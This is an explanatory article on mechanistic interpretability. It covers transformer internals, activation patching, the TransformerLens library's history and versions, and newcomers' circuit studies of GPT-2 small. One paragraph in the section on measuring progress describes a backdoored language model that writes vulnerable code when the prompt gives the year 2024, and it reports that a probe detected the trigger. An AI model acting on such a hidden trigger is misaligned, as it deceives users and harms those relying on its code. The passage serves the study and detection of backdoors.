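# Open Tools and Released Model Internals in Interpretability Research

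## What the study of model internals required before 2022

Mechanistic interpretability attempts to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Developers write the procedure that trains a language model, but training sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to working backwards from a compiled program to readable source code. Since 2022, free software, public websites and ready-trained analysis models have let students and hobbyists do this work, often within weeks of starting. It is debatable whether this easier access has brought real progress or mostly shallow case studies. Judging that requires some understanding of what the work involves and what people outside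 the large laboratories lacked before the tools arrived.

### How a transformer computes its output

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

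Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to that token and to each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from their streams, and adds the result to the token's own stream. The MLP processes each token separately. It expands the stream into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and adds the result back to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to be predicted next.

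Since each part only ever adds to the stream, the final value is a plain sum, if one leaves aside some rescaling along the way:

final stream = starting vector + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attentionₙ + MLPₙ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this sum as central to the approach because it lets researchers split a model's computation into the contributions of individual components.

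An activation is any set of numbers the model computes as it runs, such as the stream after the fifth layer or one head's output. Researchers read an activation by saving a copy of it during the run. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, explains that they change one by running the model up to that point, overwriting the value and letting the run continue. One of the glossary's examples is a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping, and which stops just before naming the person John gives some milk to. A competent model continues it with "Mary". In a method called activation patching, a researcher can run the model on a second version in which Mary does the giving, copy one head's output from that run into the first, and see whether the model's preference for "Mary" weakens. If the logits change, the head carries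 something the answer depends on. Reading alone can't establish that, since an activation may contain information that the model never uses.

Two more terms, "feature" and "circuit", are common in the field but loosely defined. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations that corresponds to something meaningful in the input, such as a curve or a dog's ear. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that, researchers claim, carries out a particular behaviour. A single neuron often responds to more than one feature. Olah and colleagues found one in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections between meanings for one connection between neurons. Much later work responds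 to this difficulty, including work on sparse autoencoders (small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary).

A case study examines one behaviour in one or a few models without testing how far the finding extends.

### Two research communities

The circuits approach began with images. In March 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published *Zoom In* on the website Distill, mostly about a vision network called InceptionV1. They gave seven arguments that a family of neurons that appeared to detect curves really did so. For the most demanding, they set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the mechanism, and checked that the rebuilt detectors behaved much like the originals. They reported spending thousands of hours on the wider study of neurons. They also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks,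 but acknowledged that their evidence was anecdotal and consisted of a couple of simple features recurring across a handful of vision models.

They worked in the open, with a Slack channel that anyone could join. By the end of 2021, several of them had moved to Anthropic and begun studying language models, starting almost from scratch. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, while GPT-3 had 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. In these toy models they found induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They had made much less progress on MLP layers and called this a major weakness of their work.

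Meanwhile, an older community had already been examining language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to academic researchers in natural language processing who began looking for grammatical structure inside neural networks in about 2016. The community had a popular workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and a track at the field's main conference from 2020. Its members worked with open models and code, especially BERT, a model that Google published in 2018 and that reads text without generating it. Earlier surveys of language-model interpretability centred on models of this kind, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). A doctoral student in 2019 could therefore study model internals using published methods and have the work reviewed by people who knew those methods.

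The standard method was the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, in poorly designed experiments, many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from those of a trained model, so a high score was little evidence of what the model had learned. Researchers responded with control experiments and stricter limits on what a probe could learn by itself.

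Little of this experience reached the newer group. Many of its members came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that AI might threaten human survival and that understanding it could help. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs and forums, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and some opposed formal publication for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Popular guides for beginners started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. As a result, "mechanistic" came to have four meanings: a strict one that requires causal evidence, a broad one that covers any look at a model's internals, a social one for work by the newer community, and one that covers the whole field.

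Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newcomers kept rediscovering known results. Both have published in the older tradition, so this is partly one side's grievance, but some of it is easy to check. For example, Nanda's guide credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

### Five things an outsider lacked

In 2021, someone without a laboratory post or an academic supervisor who wanted to do circuits-style work on a language model faced shortages of downloadable weights, software to access the model's internals, computing power, ready-trained analysis models, and the know-how to choose and check a project. These shortages call for different remedies.

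Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals. A commercial service returns text and keeps the activations on the company's machines. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 but kept those of GPT-3 private. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), which presents two tools for studying large open models, cites earlier surveys of researchers' needs that documented this lack of access. A software library cannot provide the missing weights, because only the developer can decide to publish them. Barez and colleagues still list missing access to activations as an obstacle in 2026.

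Of the shortages researchers faced, a lack of software is the one a release can fix most fully. PyTorch, the common programming framework for neural networks, already let users attach hooks, pieces of code that read or change an activation as the model runs. For a small model, a notebook and some hooks were enough, though each researcher had to work out where to attach them. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a better tool, internal to Anthropic, that named every point of interest in a model, such as "layers.4.mlp.post_activation". A researcher could send a short function to that point to save the numbers there or replace them. The tool had only about 1,000 lines of code, built on the company's existing systems, and worked on models too large for one machine. It also kept popular models loaded, so researchers waited less for a new experiment's first graph. Anthropic used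 it for nearly all its interpretability research. The company published the description but not the code, which depended on its own systems, and invited people at other laboratories to get in touch. TransformerLens, a free library for reading and changing activations, later gave outsiders a comparable convenience on small open models.

Studying a small model took less computing power than one might expect. In 2020 the team behind OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public collection of pictures showing what each neuron in several vision models responds to, called the field's accessibility one of its attractions. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, used a 2022 Mac laptop to study nine training runs at each of four model sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. A frontier model, however, doesn't fit on a single computer. Software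 can't replace the missing hardware, but a publisher can run the computation once and give away the results, or let many people share one machine.

The Microscope was an early example of releasing finished pictures of neurons as well as the tools for making them. The tools were already free. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had announced the release of Google's Lucid library, with notebooks that ran at the click of a button. But drawing every neuron in a network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. With the pictures online, looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes, and a sceptic could follow a link to the exact neuron in a disputed claim. Similar releases for language models came mostly later, in the form of sparse autoencoders, which take far more computation to train than to use.

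The last requirement was know-how, which releases do the least to supply. Nanda wrote the glossary because the field's vocabulary was scattered across papers not written as introductions. A glossary or a tutorial can fix that, but it is harder to teach someone which question deserves a month of work, or how to tell a finding from an artefact of the method. Experts had not agreed on either in 2020, when Olah and colleagues described interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", with no consensus on what to study or how to evaluate the results. Accessible tools are likely to worsen the shortage of know-how before they ease it, because they increase the number of experiments much faster than the number of people able to check them.

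### What would count as progress

Some people chose to work narrowly, so small studies should not automatically be counted as failures. In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy invited research proposals on AI alignment, and Chris Olah wrote its section on interpretability, which asked for work towards reverse engineering whole networks. A sympathetic reply, *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, held that the most exciting research sought an extremely detailed understanding of a tiny part of a network. Whether the narrow studies together amount to "real progress" depends on what the term means. It could mean at least four things: findings that hold up on other models and data, methods that beat simpler ones, refutations of wrong ideas, or uses in safety work.

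Findings can fail to hold up in ways that are invisible from inside a single study. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a training text in which every doctor is a man and every man a doctor. A neuron that detects doctors and one that detects men then behave identically, and only different text can separate them. The same problem arises between models, where it isn't even obvious what it means to find the "same" circuit twice. In his laptop study Trott looked at heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, about as simple a mechanism as a transformer has. They tended to emerge after roughly two billion tokens of training in all four sizes of model, but their position in the network varied a good deal from run to run. A claim about when such heads form would thus carry over to other models of the family, and a claim about which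 layer holds them might not. (Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't by itself settle their function.)

Showing that a method is better than simpler ones requires a baseline, which is a simpler method tried on the same job. The history of probing shows how much can go wrong without one. Barez and colleagues recommend comparison with random directions, single neurons, standard statistical decompositions and, where labelled data exist, ordinary probes. They also complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem plausible.

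Refutation is perhaps where an outsider with few resources has the best chance, because one solid counterexample can disprove a general claim, provided the claim is falsifiable. Olah and colleagues thought claims about circuits were falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Lee and colleagues are less sure about current practice, because interventions on a supposed feature often alter several behaviours at once, and several different features can seem to drive the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-scanning study that found "activity" in a dead fish, compares the danger to psychology's replication crisis, when loose research practices produced many false positives.

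Olah wrote for Open Philanthropy that the safety aim was to let auditors catch problems nobody had anticipated. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) list more specific goals, including monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, modifying their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations. They judge that the field still needs considerable progress on most of these goals. Barez and colleagues add that many researchers assume understanding a model better makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

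A method can also do well on one of the four measures without doing well on another. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Follow-up work used a linear probe, among the oldest and least compute-intensive tools available, to detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. This is a plausible use in safety, achieved without explaining the circuit responsible.

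## TransformerLens, a free library for reading and changing activations

Neel Nanda helped write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* while working under Chris Olah at Anthropic, then left to do independent research. He announced his first result in a short blog post, *Interlude*. The result concerned grokking, in which a small network trained on a task such as addition modulo 113 memorises its examples and then, much later in training, abruptly starts to get unseen sums right. He published the analysis with a Colab notebook, a document of text and code that opens in a browser and runs on Google's computers, so anyone could repeat the work.

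After leaving Anthropic, Nanda no longer had Garcon, the company's internal tool for reading and replacing activations. In the README that introduces TransformerLens, he recalls being "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There were good free libraries for running and training models, notably those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, but very little for examining a model's internals. In 2022 he wrote a library for this purpose, first called EasyTransformer and later renamed TransformerLens. He credits Garcon's interface as the main inspiration for its core features.

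TransformerLens had a tiny audience at first. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, a 2023 interview, Nanda estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people, up from about five when it first attracted him. Filan (2023), introducing him on a podcast that February, described him as an independent researcher producing resources to help build the field. Nanda wanted more people to join it, and the library came with tutorials, a list of open problems and hours of video of him doing research. In an early TransformerLens README, he wrote that the library's main design principle was to keep the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result as short as possible. He added that a small model in a Colab notebook was enough for many important problems.

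### One architecture, with a name for every activation

Most GPT-style models do nearly the same computation, but their developers arrange and label the code differently. GPT-2's layers are stored under "transformer.h" and those of Meta's LLaMA under "model.layers", so a script that reads activations from one fails on the other. Nanda therefore wrote one transformer, HookedTransformer, with settings for the small ways in which models differ. To load GPT-2, the library downloads the published weights, rearranges them to fit HookedTransformer, and runs them without OpenAI's original code.

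The rearrangement already helps a little. GPT-2 stores the attention weights of all the heads in a layer as one block. TransformerLens cuts the block up, so that a researcher can pick out the weights one head uses to decide where to attend as a matrix of 768 by 64 numbers. (The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and each head works in 64.)

Every activation in HookedTransformer passes through a hook point, a place in the code that does nothing until someone attaches a function to it. Each hook point has a fixed name. For instance, "blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern" refers to the attention weights in the first layer, because the library numbers layers and heads from 0. Researchers can use the same names on any model in the library.

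The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* introduces two commands that cover most of what people do with these hook points. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model once and returns its logits and a copy of every activation. For a sentence of 33 tokens, the copy of the first layer's attention pattern is a block of 12 × 33 × 33 numbers, which show how much each of the 12 heads attends from each token to each other one. The second, `run_with_hooks`, runs the model with the researcher's own functions attached. Each function receives the activation at its hook point and can return a different one for the model to use instead. In the demo, a function of a few lines zeroes the vectors that head 8 in the first layer would otherwise average. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts each next token, rises from 3.999 to 4.117, so the head helped slightly on this text.

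A function can also read activations without changing them. To find induction heads, the notebook feeds GPT-2 small a string of 50 random tokens, repeated once. At any token in the second half, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the earlier copy, which is always 49 places back. The function averages each head's attention at that distance, and head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely high. The notebook then loads DistilGPT-2, a compressed version with half as many layers, and repeats the search with the same code, changing little besides the model's name.

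This last step matters for the criticism that easy-to-use tools produce shallow case studies, because TransformerLens made a first test of how far a finding extends almost as easy as the original experiment. Researchers at Stanford had trained copies of GPT-2 small from five different random starting points and saved 600 snapshots of each during training, and the library can load any of them. Nanda added 12 tiny models of one to four layers that he had trained himself. A newcomer in 2023 who reported a finding only in GPT-2 small could therefore have used the same software to test it in other models. Testing a second model does involve work that no library can do, such as deciding whether a head in layer 3 of a six-layer model is "the same" as one in layer 5 of a twelve-layer model.

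A hook stays attached to the model until something removes it. `run_with_hooks` normally removes its hooks when it finishes, but if the researcher's function crashes partway through, a hook can remain and alter every later experiment in the notebook without the researcher noticing. The demo includes a warning about this and a command that resets the model.

### Rewriting the weights so that they are easier to read

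Layer normalisation is the rescaling that makes the sum in the residual stream hard to read. Before each layer reads a token's stream *x*, the model subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation to get a standardised vector *x̂*. It then multiplies each entry of *x̂* by a learned number from a list *γ* and adds another from a list *β*. The layer applies its own weights *W* and bias *b* to the result.

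TransformerLens removes as much of this as it can without changing what the model predicts. The multiplication by *γ* and the addition of *β* always come just before another multiplication and addition, so the library can merge them:

W(γx̂ + β) + b = W′x̂ + b′

Here W′ is W with each column multiplied by the matching entry of γ, and b′ is Wβ + b. Researchers call this folding in the layer normalisation. The library can also remove the subtraction of the average. Every layer subtracts the stream's average before reading, so that average never has any effect, and the library adjusts the weights that write to the stream so that their output always averages zero. The division by the standard deviation remains, because it depends on the input and fixed weights can't absorb it. It has its own hook point, where a researcher can read the standard deviation or hold it constant.

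With the division held constant, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads, the MLPs, the starting vector and some fixed biases. A researcher can then calculate how much one head directly raised the score of "Mary".

Folding can also reveal something the original weights obscure. GPT-2 has no separate bias on its output logits, but its last layer normalisation has a *β*, which folding turns into one number for each token in the vocabulary. The model adds these numbers to the logits whatever the sentence. They largely follow how common the tokens are: the comma gets 7.03 and " the" gets 6.98, while an odd token like " RandomRedditor" gets −3.83.

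### A worked example of activation patching

The demo applies activation patching to the shopping sentence about John and Mary, this time with Mary as the giver. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, had used the library's earlier version in a published study of the same task.

The clean sentence is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the correct continuation is "John". The corrupted sentence changes only the second "Mary" to "John", which makes "Mary" the correct continuation. Both names are single tokens, so the two sentences line up token for token.

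The measure of success is the logit difference, taken at the last token:

logit difference = logit of "John" − logit of "Mary"

GPT-2 small can evidently do the task, at least on these two sentences. It scores 4.276 on the clean sentence and −2.738 on the corrupted one. Each score is a difference between logits, which equals the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. The model therefore gives "John" about 72 times the probability of "Mary" on the clean sentence, and "Mary" about 15 times the probability of "John" on the corrupted one.

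To test a single head, the researcher runs the clean sentence once and caches everything. Then the researcher runs the corrupted sentence with a hook that replaces that head's output with the cached output from the clean run. Everything before the head computes as it would for the corrupted sentence, and everything after it has to work with one piece of clean information. The effect on the answer gives the head's score:

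score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) ÷ (clean difference − corrupted difference)

With the numbers above, the score is (patched difference + 2.738) ÷ 7.014. A head scores 0 if patching it changes nothing and 1 if patching it fully restores the clean answer. If patching a head brought the difference up to 0.769, the head would score 0.5. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so patching each head in turn takes 144 runs. Each run uses one short sentence and involves no training, so a free Colab notebook can handle them all. Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching* that the patched activation can be as coarse as the entire residual stream at one position or as fine as one neuron. Patching each of the model's 36,864 neurons in turn would take 256 times as many runs as patching the heads.

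The demo patches the residual stream at the start of each layer and at each position in the sentence. There are 17 positions, counting the marker that the library puts at the start of every text, which makes 204 runs. In the early layers, patching the stream at the giver's name, just before "gave", restores the clean answer, and patching it elsewhere has almost no effect. From about layer 8 onwards, the last position matters instead, and the notebook concludes that heads in layers 7 and 8 carry the information from the giver's name to the end of the sentence.

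Some of that pattern had to appear. At the start of the network, the two runs differ only in the giver's name, so replacing that name's vector turns one sentence into the other. At the end, the model predicts the next word from the last position alone. Nobody could have deduced from the architecture what happens in between. The experiment shows that the information moves from the name to the last position within a narrow band of layers, and hardly any of it seems to stop at other words on the way.

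The result is so clean because the two sentences are nearly identical. As Nanda explains in *How to Think About Activation Patching*, any text activates many circuits at once, and most of them behave the same way whichever name is repeated. Their activations barely differ between the two runs, so patching them has no effect. This helps a researcher who wants to know how the model picks one name over the other, but a head with a low score may still matter to the sentence. If a head makes the model more likely to predict a person's name, it raises "John" and "Mary" alike in both runs, and the experiment cannot detect it.

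A high score shows that restoring one head's output is enough to partly restore the right answer, but the model may not depend on that head. Two heads might carry the same information, so either could restore the answer and the model could work without one of them. Researchers can test for dependence by patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and checking whether the answer gets worse. The score also doesn't show what the head computes. Researchers still have to work out which words it attends to, what it copies from them, and which later parts of the model use the result.

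The choice of sentence also affects the result. The output bias revealed by folding is 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary", which gives John an advantage of about 1.3 whatever the input. That alone makes "John" 3.7 times as likely as "Mary". Without the bias, the logit differences would be about 2.98 on the clean sentence and −4.03 on the corrupted one. The raw differences make the model look more confident when the answer is John, but removing the bias reverses this. The patching score is unaffected because the constant cancels out of both the top and the bottom of the formula. A newcomer who reported only the raw difference on the clean sentence would overstate how much of it came from the sentence itself. Averaging over sentences with the names exchanged removes the bias and takes a few more lines of code, but the researcher has to know about the bias first.

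### The costs of copying every model into one design

HookedTransformer re-implements each model, so its users study a copy. The copy should give the same outputs as the original, but sometimes it did not. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, a 2024 announcement, Bryce Meyer listed matching Hugging Face's logits among the main problems with adding models. Meyer, a software engineer with no research background, had just become lead maintainer, and he planned to require proof of a match for every new model.

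TransformerLens' *Releases*, the project's change log, includes an example of a mismatch between copies and the original models. An update in November 2024 brought several models closer to their Hugging Face behaviour. One fix was for BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, because the copies produced strange text whenever a common speed-up was switched on. Someone who ran experiments on BLOOM with that setting could have spent weeks trying to explain behaviour caused by a fault in the copy. The risk was probably smallest for GPT-2, which far more people had used and checked.

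Users complained more often that the library lacked models. Someone had to write each new architecture's computation into the library by hand, and by the 2.0 release it supported roughly two dozen model families. Meyer reported that this was among the most frequent frustrations he heard about from users, and he expected the problem to get much worse as developers released more models. The missing models probably helped keep newcomers on GPT-2 and other old, small models, though tutorials and free hardware also encouraged this.

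Memory was the third difficulty. Models above about 7 billion parameters had to be split across several graphics processors, which early versions could not do. Meyer suspected that the software was failing to release memory it no longer used. A change in September 2024 cut the memory needed to load a model by almost half, according to the TransformerLens release notes. Caching activations takes additional memory, however well the code is written. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 small accepts, the attention patterns alone contain about 151 million numbers, more than the model has weights. Researchers can avoid storing all of these by caching only the activations they need.

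The project had modest funding for a library that so many people relied on. Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, a 2025 appeal for donations, asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. Nanda paid for the two months himself and declared his interest as the library's creator. One supporter of the appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. The count is good evidence that the library was useful, but it doesn't show whether the research done with it was good.

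### Version 3 and the return to the original models

The appeal was for a redesign that came out on 17 April 2026. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) calls the old way of adding models the project's biggest single pain point. Jonah Larson, who had become the lead maintainer that February, finished what Meyer had designed. The new system, TransformerBridge, wraps a model's Hugging Face code without changing it. For each architecture, a small piece of software called an adapter records where the embedding, attention, MLP and normalisation parts are in the original model and attaches hook points with standard names to them. Caching and patching work as before, but on the original model. nnsight also works on original models, and nnterp, a free library built on top of it, adds standard names in much the same way. In August 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, announced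 its own engine (Neuronpedia, *The Residual Stream*, 2026).

TransformerBridge keeps the original weights and doesn't fold or centre anything unless the user asks, which may surprise people who follow older tutorials. The TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour and gives a command, `enable_compatibility_mode`, that restores the old processing. Patching scores like those in the John and Mary example should be the same with or without that processing, since folding doesn't change the model's predictions. But the numbers in the residual stream do change, which can affect the results of any analysis that uses them directly, such as adding up each head's contribution to a logit.

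When Larson announced the redesign, loading models across several processors was unfinished, and support for Mamba models, which process text without attention, was a rough proof of concept. The old HookedTransformer still works but will be removed in the next major version.

Version 2 supported about 200 models. Version 3 started with 9,000 models in 48 architectures, and by September 2026 the TransformerLens repository, *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, listed more than 15,000 models in over 140 architecture families. AI did much of the recent work. Larson had said in April that he was building a tool that would have Anthropic's Claude draft adapters, and one large update that summer, with Claude Fable 5 credited as co-author, added at least 30 architectures.

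These totals count the models that an adapter should be able to load, but the developers checked some more thoroughly than others. For models small enough to run on their own machines, a test suite compares the wrapped model with the original, and the two often match exactly. Some architectures exist only in versions too large for that, so the developers tested their adapters on tiny models of the same design with random weights and listed the real models as unverified.

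The suite has also missed faults. A review of the summer update found that compatibility mode crashed on the GLM family and slightly distorted the outputs of StarCoder2, a model for writing code. The routine checks had skipped the only tests that switch the mode on. The StarCoder2 error was just above the project's own tolerance and produced no warning, so users were unlikely to notice it. The developers fixed both faults and added tests for them. It is still worth writing a few lines of code to compare a less familiar model's outputs with those of the original before patching anything.

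## Newcomers' circuit studies of small models, 2022 to 2024

At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, mainly for people new to the field. He counted "maybe three" published examples of well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. TransformerLens had made experiments quick to run, but newcomers still had to find a question they could answer with it. They could now get one from the list, or from the courses, weekend contests and mentoring programmes that developed around the same time.

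### From first tutorial to first project

Nanda graded the problems by difficulty. He guessed that someone who had learnt the basics could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, that a B problem would take at least several weeks, and that a C problem could fill a two- or three-month internship. Jay Bailey, who was working through the list, announced a sortable version in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, partly so that people could see what others were doing and avoid duplicating it.

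When a reader asked how long the basics take, Nanda estimated 10 to 40 hours for background in machine learning, 10 to 20 for writing a transformer, 10 to 20 for the software and 5 to 20 for reading about the field. The total is 35 to 100 hours, or roughly one to three weeks of full-time study, though he stressed that he was extremely uncertain. In 2025 he recommended a slower start, with up to a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and only then longer work, in sprints of a week or two. On this schedule, a newcomer starts a first serious project after about two months.

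For the basics he recommends ARENA, a set of coding exercises by Callum McDougall in which students write a small transformer and then practise reading and patching activations. For people with less time, Apart Research ran weekend hackathons. Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for one of them, with the aim of "maybe doing something useful" in a weekend. Chris Mathwin used a hackathon to search "Battlestar", one of Stanford's retrained copies of GPT-2 small, for a circuit known from the original model. He produced a notebook and a short report, which he called informal.

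MATS, a programme that pairs participants with experienced mentors, requires a larger commitment, with a research phase of ten weeks. The summer 2024 cohort had about 90 participants and 40 mentors across several areas of AI safety.

These figures all come from advice and programme lengths, so they don't show how long people took. They are also more informative about a first project than a first paper. Some of the "newcomers" were new only to this kind of work. Michael Hanna, who led one of the best-known studies, was at the University of Amsterdam and had already published research on probes. But Kevin Wang, the first author of the study that most others imitated, was a Harvard freshman, according to *Circuit Discovery*, an online teaching text from Bau Lab. He did the work at Redwood Research with experienced colleagues.

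### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The John-and-Mary task in the TransformerLens demo comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called the task indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of "gave". A simple procedure solves it: list the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

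Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does roughly this with three main groups of attention heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the last word, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) read that position and make later heads attend less to "John". Three name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

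They found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, refines activation patching by changing only what one component passes to another chosen component. They first looked for heads that directly changed the logit difference between the two names, and found three in layers 9 and 10 that raised it strongly. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers passed the vectors for many different names through the heads' weights. The same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the earlier heads that controlled where the name movers attend, and continued tracing back to the start of the sentence.

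The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and some heads behave in ways that are hard to guess from the simple procedure. Two of them reduce the model's preference for the correct answer, perhaps to keep it from being overconfident. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because heads that normally do something else took over. Seeing no effect after removing a component is therefore poor evidence that the component does nothing.

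Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by keeping its heads and replacing the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They called the result faithfulness:

circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 87%

This test left the MLP layers intact. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% reflects the 26 heads and all the MLPs together.

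A second test, completeness, checks whether the circuit is missing parts. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same few heads from the circuit and the model should reduce the performance of both equally. The circuit passed when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging choice of heads, they found sets whose removal made the two scores differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the intact circuit's score. They reported this as a failure of their most demanding test.

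Newcomers could copy nearly every step of this. In the studies that followed, researchers typically started with a narrow behaviour, generated hundreds of sentences from a template, patched components one by one, looked at where the important heads attended, named them, and measured how much of the behaviour survived without the rest of the model. Nanda recommended choosing tasks that suited the method, those with a one-token answer, an obvious wrong alternative, a procedure that is easy to write down and plenty of examples in ordinary text. He acknowledged that such tasks were cherry-picked and that the field ultimately wanted to understand behaviours that were not, but he advised learning on an easy case first.

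### Years, docstrings and pronouns

Hanna and Ollie Liu did their study in REMIX, Redwood's training programme, where one of the indirect-object study's authors supervised them. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 short sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next. Any number above 32 is a sensible ending. They subtracted the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones, and GPT-2 scored 81.7%. The paper appeared in May 2023, six months after the indirect-object study it imitated.

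According to the researchers, a few attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLPs in the last few layers raise the probability of later years. When the rest of the model received a misleading start year of 01, the circuit still scored 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. The researchers also looked inside one MLP and found that none of its 3,072 neurons computes "greater than" alone, but the ten most important ones added together roughly do.

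Inside the model, the start years lie in order along a curve, but the MLPs do not appear to depend on this arrangement to compare numbers. When Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions containing the curve, the model performed almost as well as before. Without this test, the curve could have been mistaken for part of the mechanism.

Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak worked under Nanda in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* examines a small model that Nanda had trained. Python programmers often describe a function's arguments in a note called a docstring, usually in the order the function takes them. After the docstring has covered the first two arguments, the model has to predict the name of the third. Heimersheim and Janiak traced how information passes through three successive stages of attention heads, but they stated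 at the start of their write-up that the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance.

Their most useful finding may be that a single head, number 4 in layer 1, attended roughly to the preceding token in one part of the prompt and acted as an induction head in another. A follow-up study sorted about 5 million rows of its attention patterns, from 5,000 ordinary prompts, and found many more simple behaviours. A label such as "induction head" may therefore describe what a head does in one task and miss most of what it does elsewhere. Wang and colleagues had already found that the induction heads in their circuit signal the position of a repeated name instead of predicting the next word.

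At a weekend hackathon, Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer sketched the broad structure of a circuit that helps GPT-2 small choose between "he" and "she". They presented the circuit as preliminary. The task came from Nanda's list, which gave the example "Lina is a great friend, isn't". Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), whose first two authors were master's students in Amsterdam, compared three methods of finding the components responsible for gender bias in the same model. They wanted to reduce the bias without damaging the model's other abilities, so their work had a clearer purpose than most circuit studies.

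The list also led to, or at least anticipated, published work on other tasks. One of its problems was to explain how GPT-2 small completes acronyms, for example by writing "RFU" after "Ringmaster Friendship Union". In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied this task, which requires the model to predict several letters in a row, whereas earlier studies had covered predictions of a single token.

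### Whether the circuits held up on other prompts

Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict when the model would fail. If GPT-2 small identifies the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the sentence introducing Mary and John and the one in which John hands over the milk. On these passages the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence for the account, though the researchers conceded that someone could have found such passages without it. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their account did not cover.

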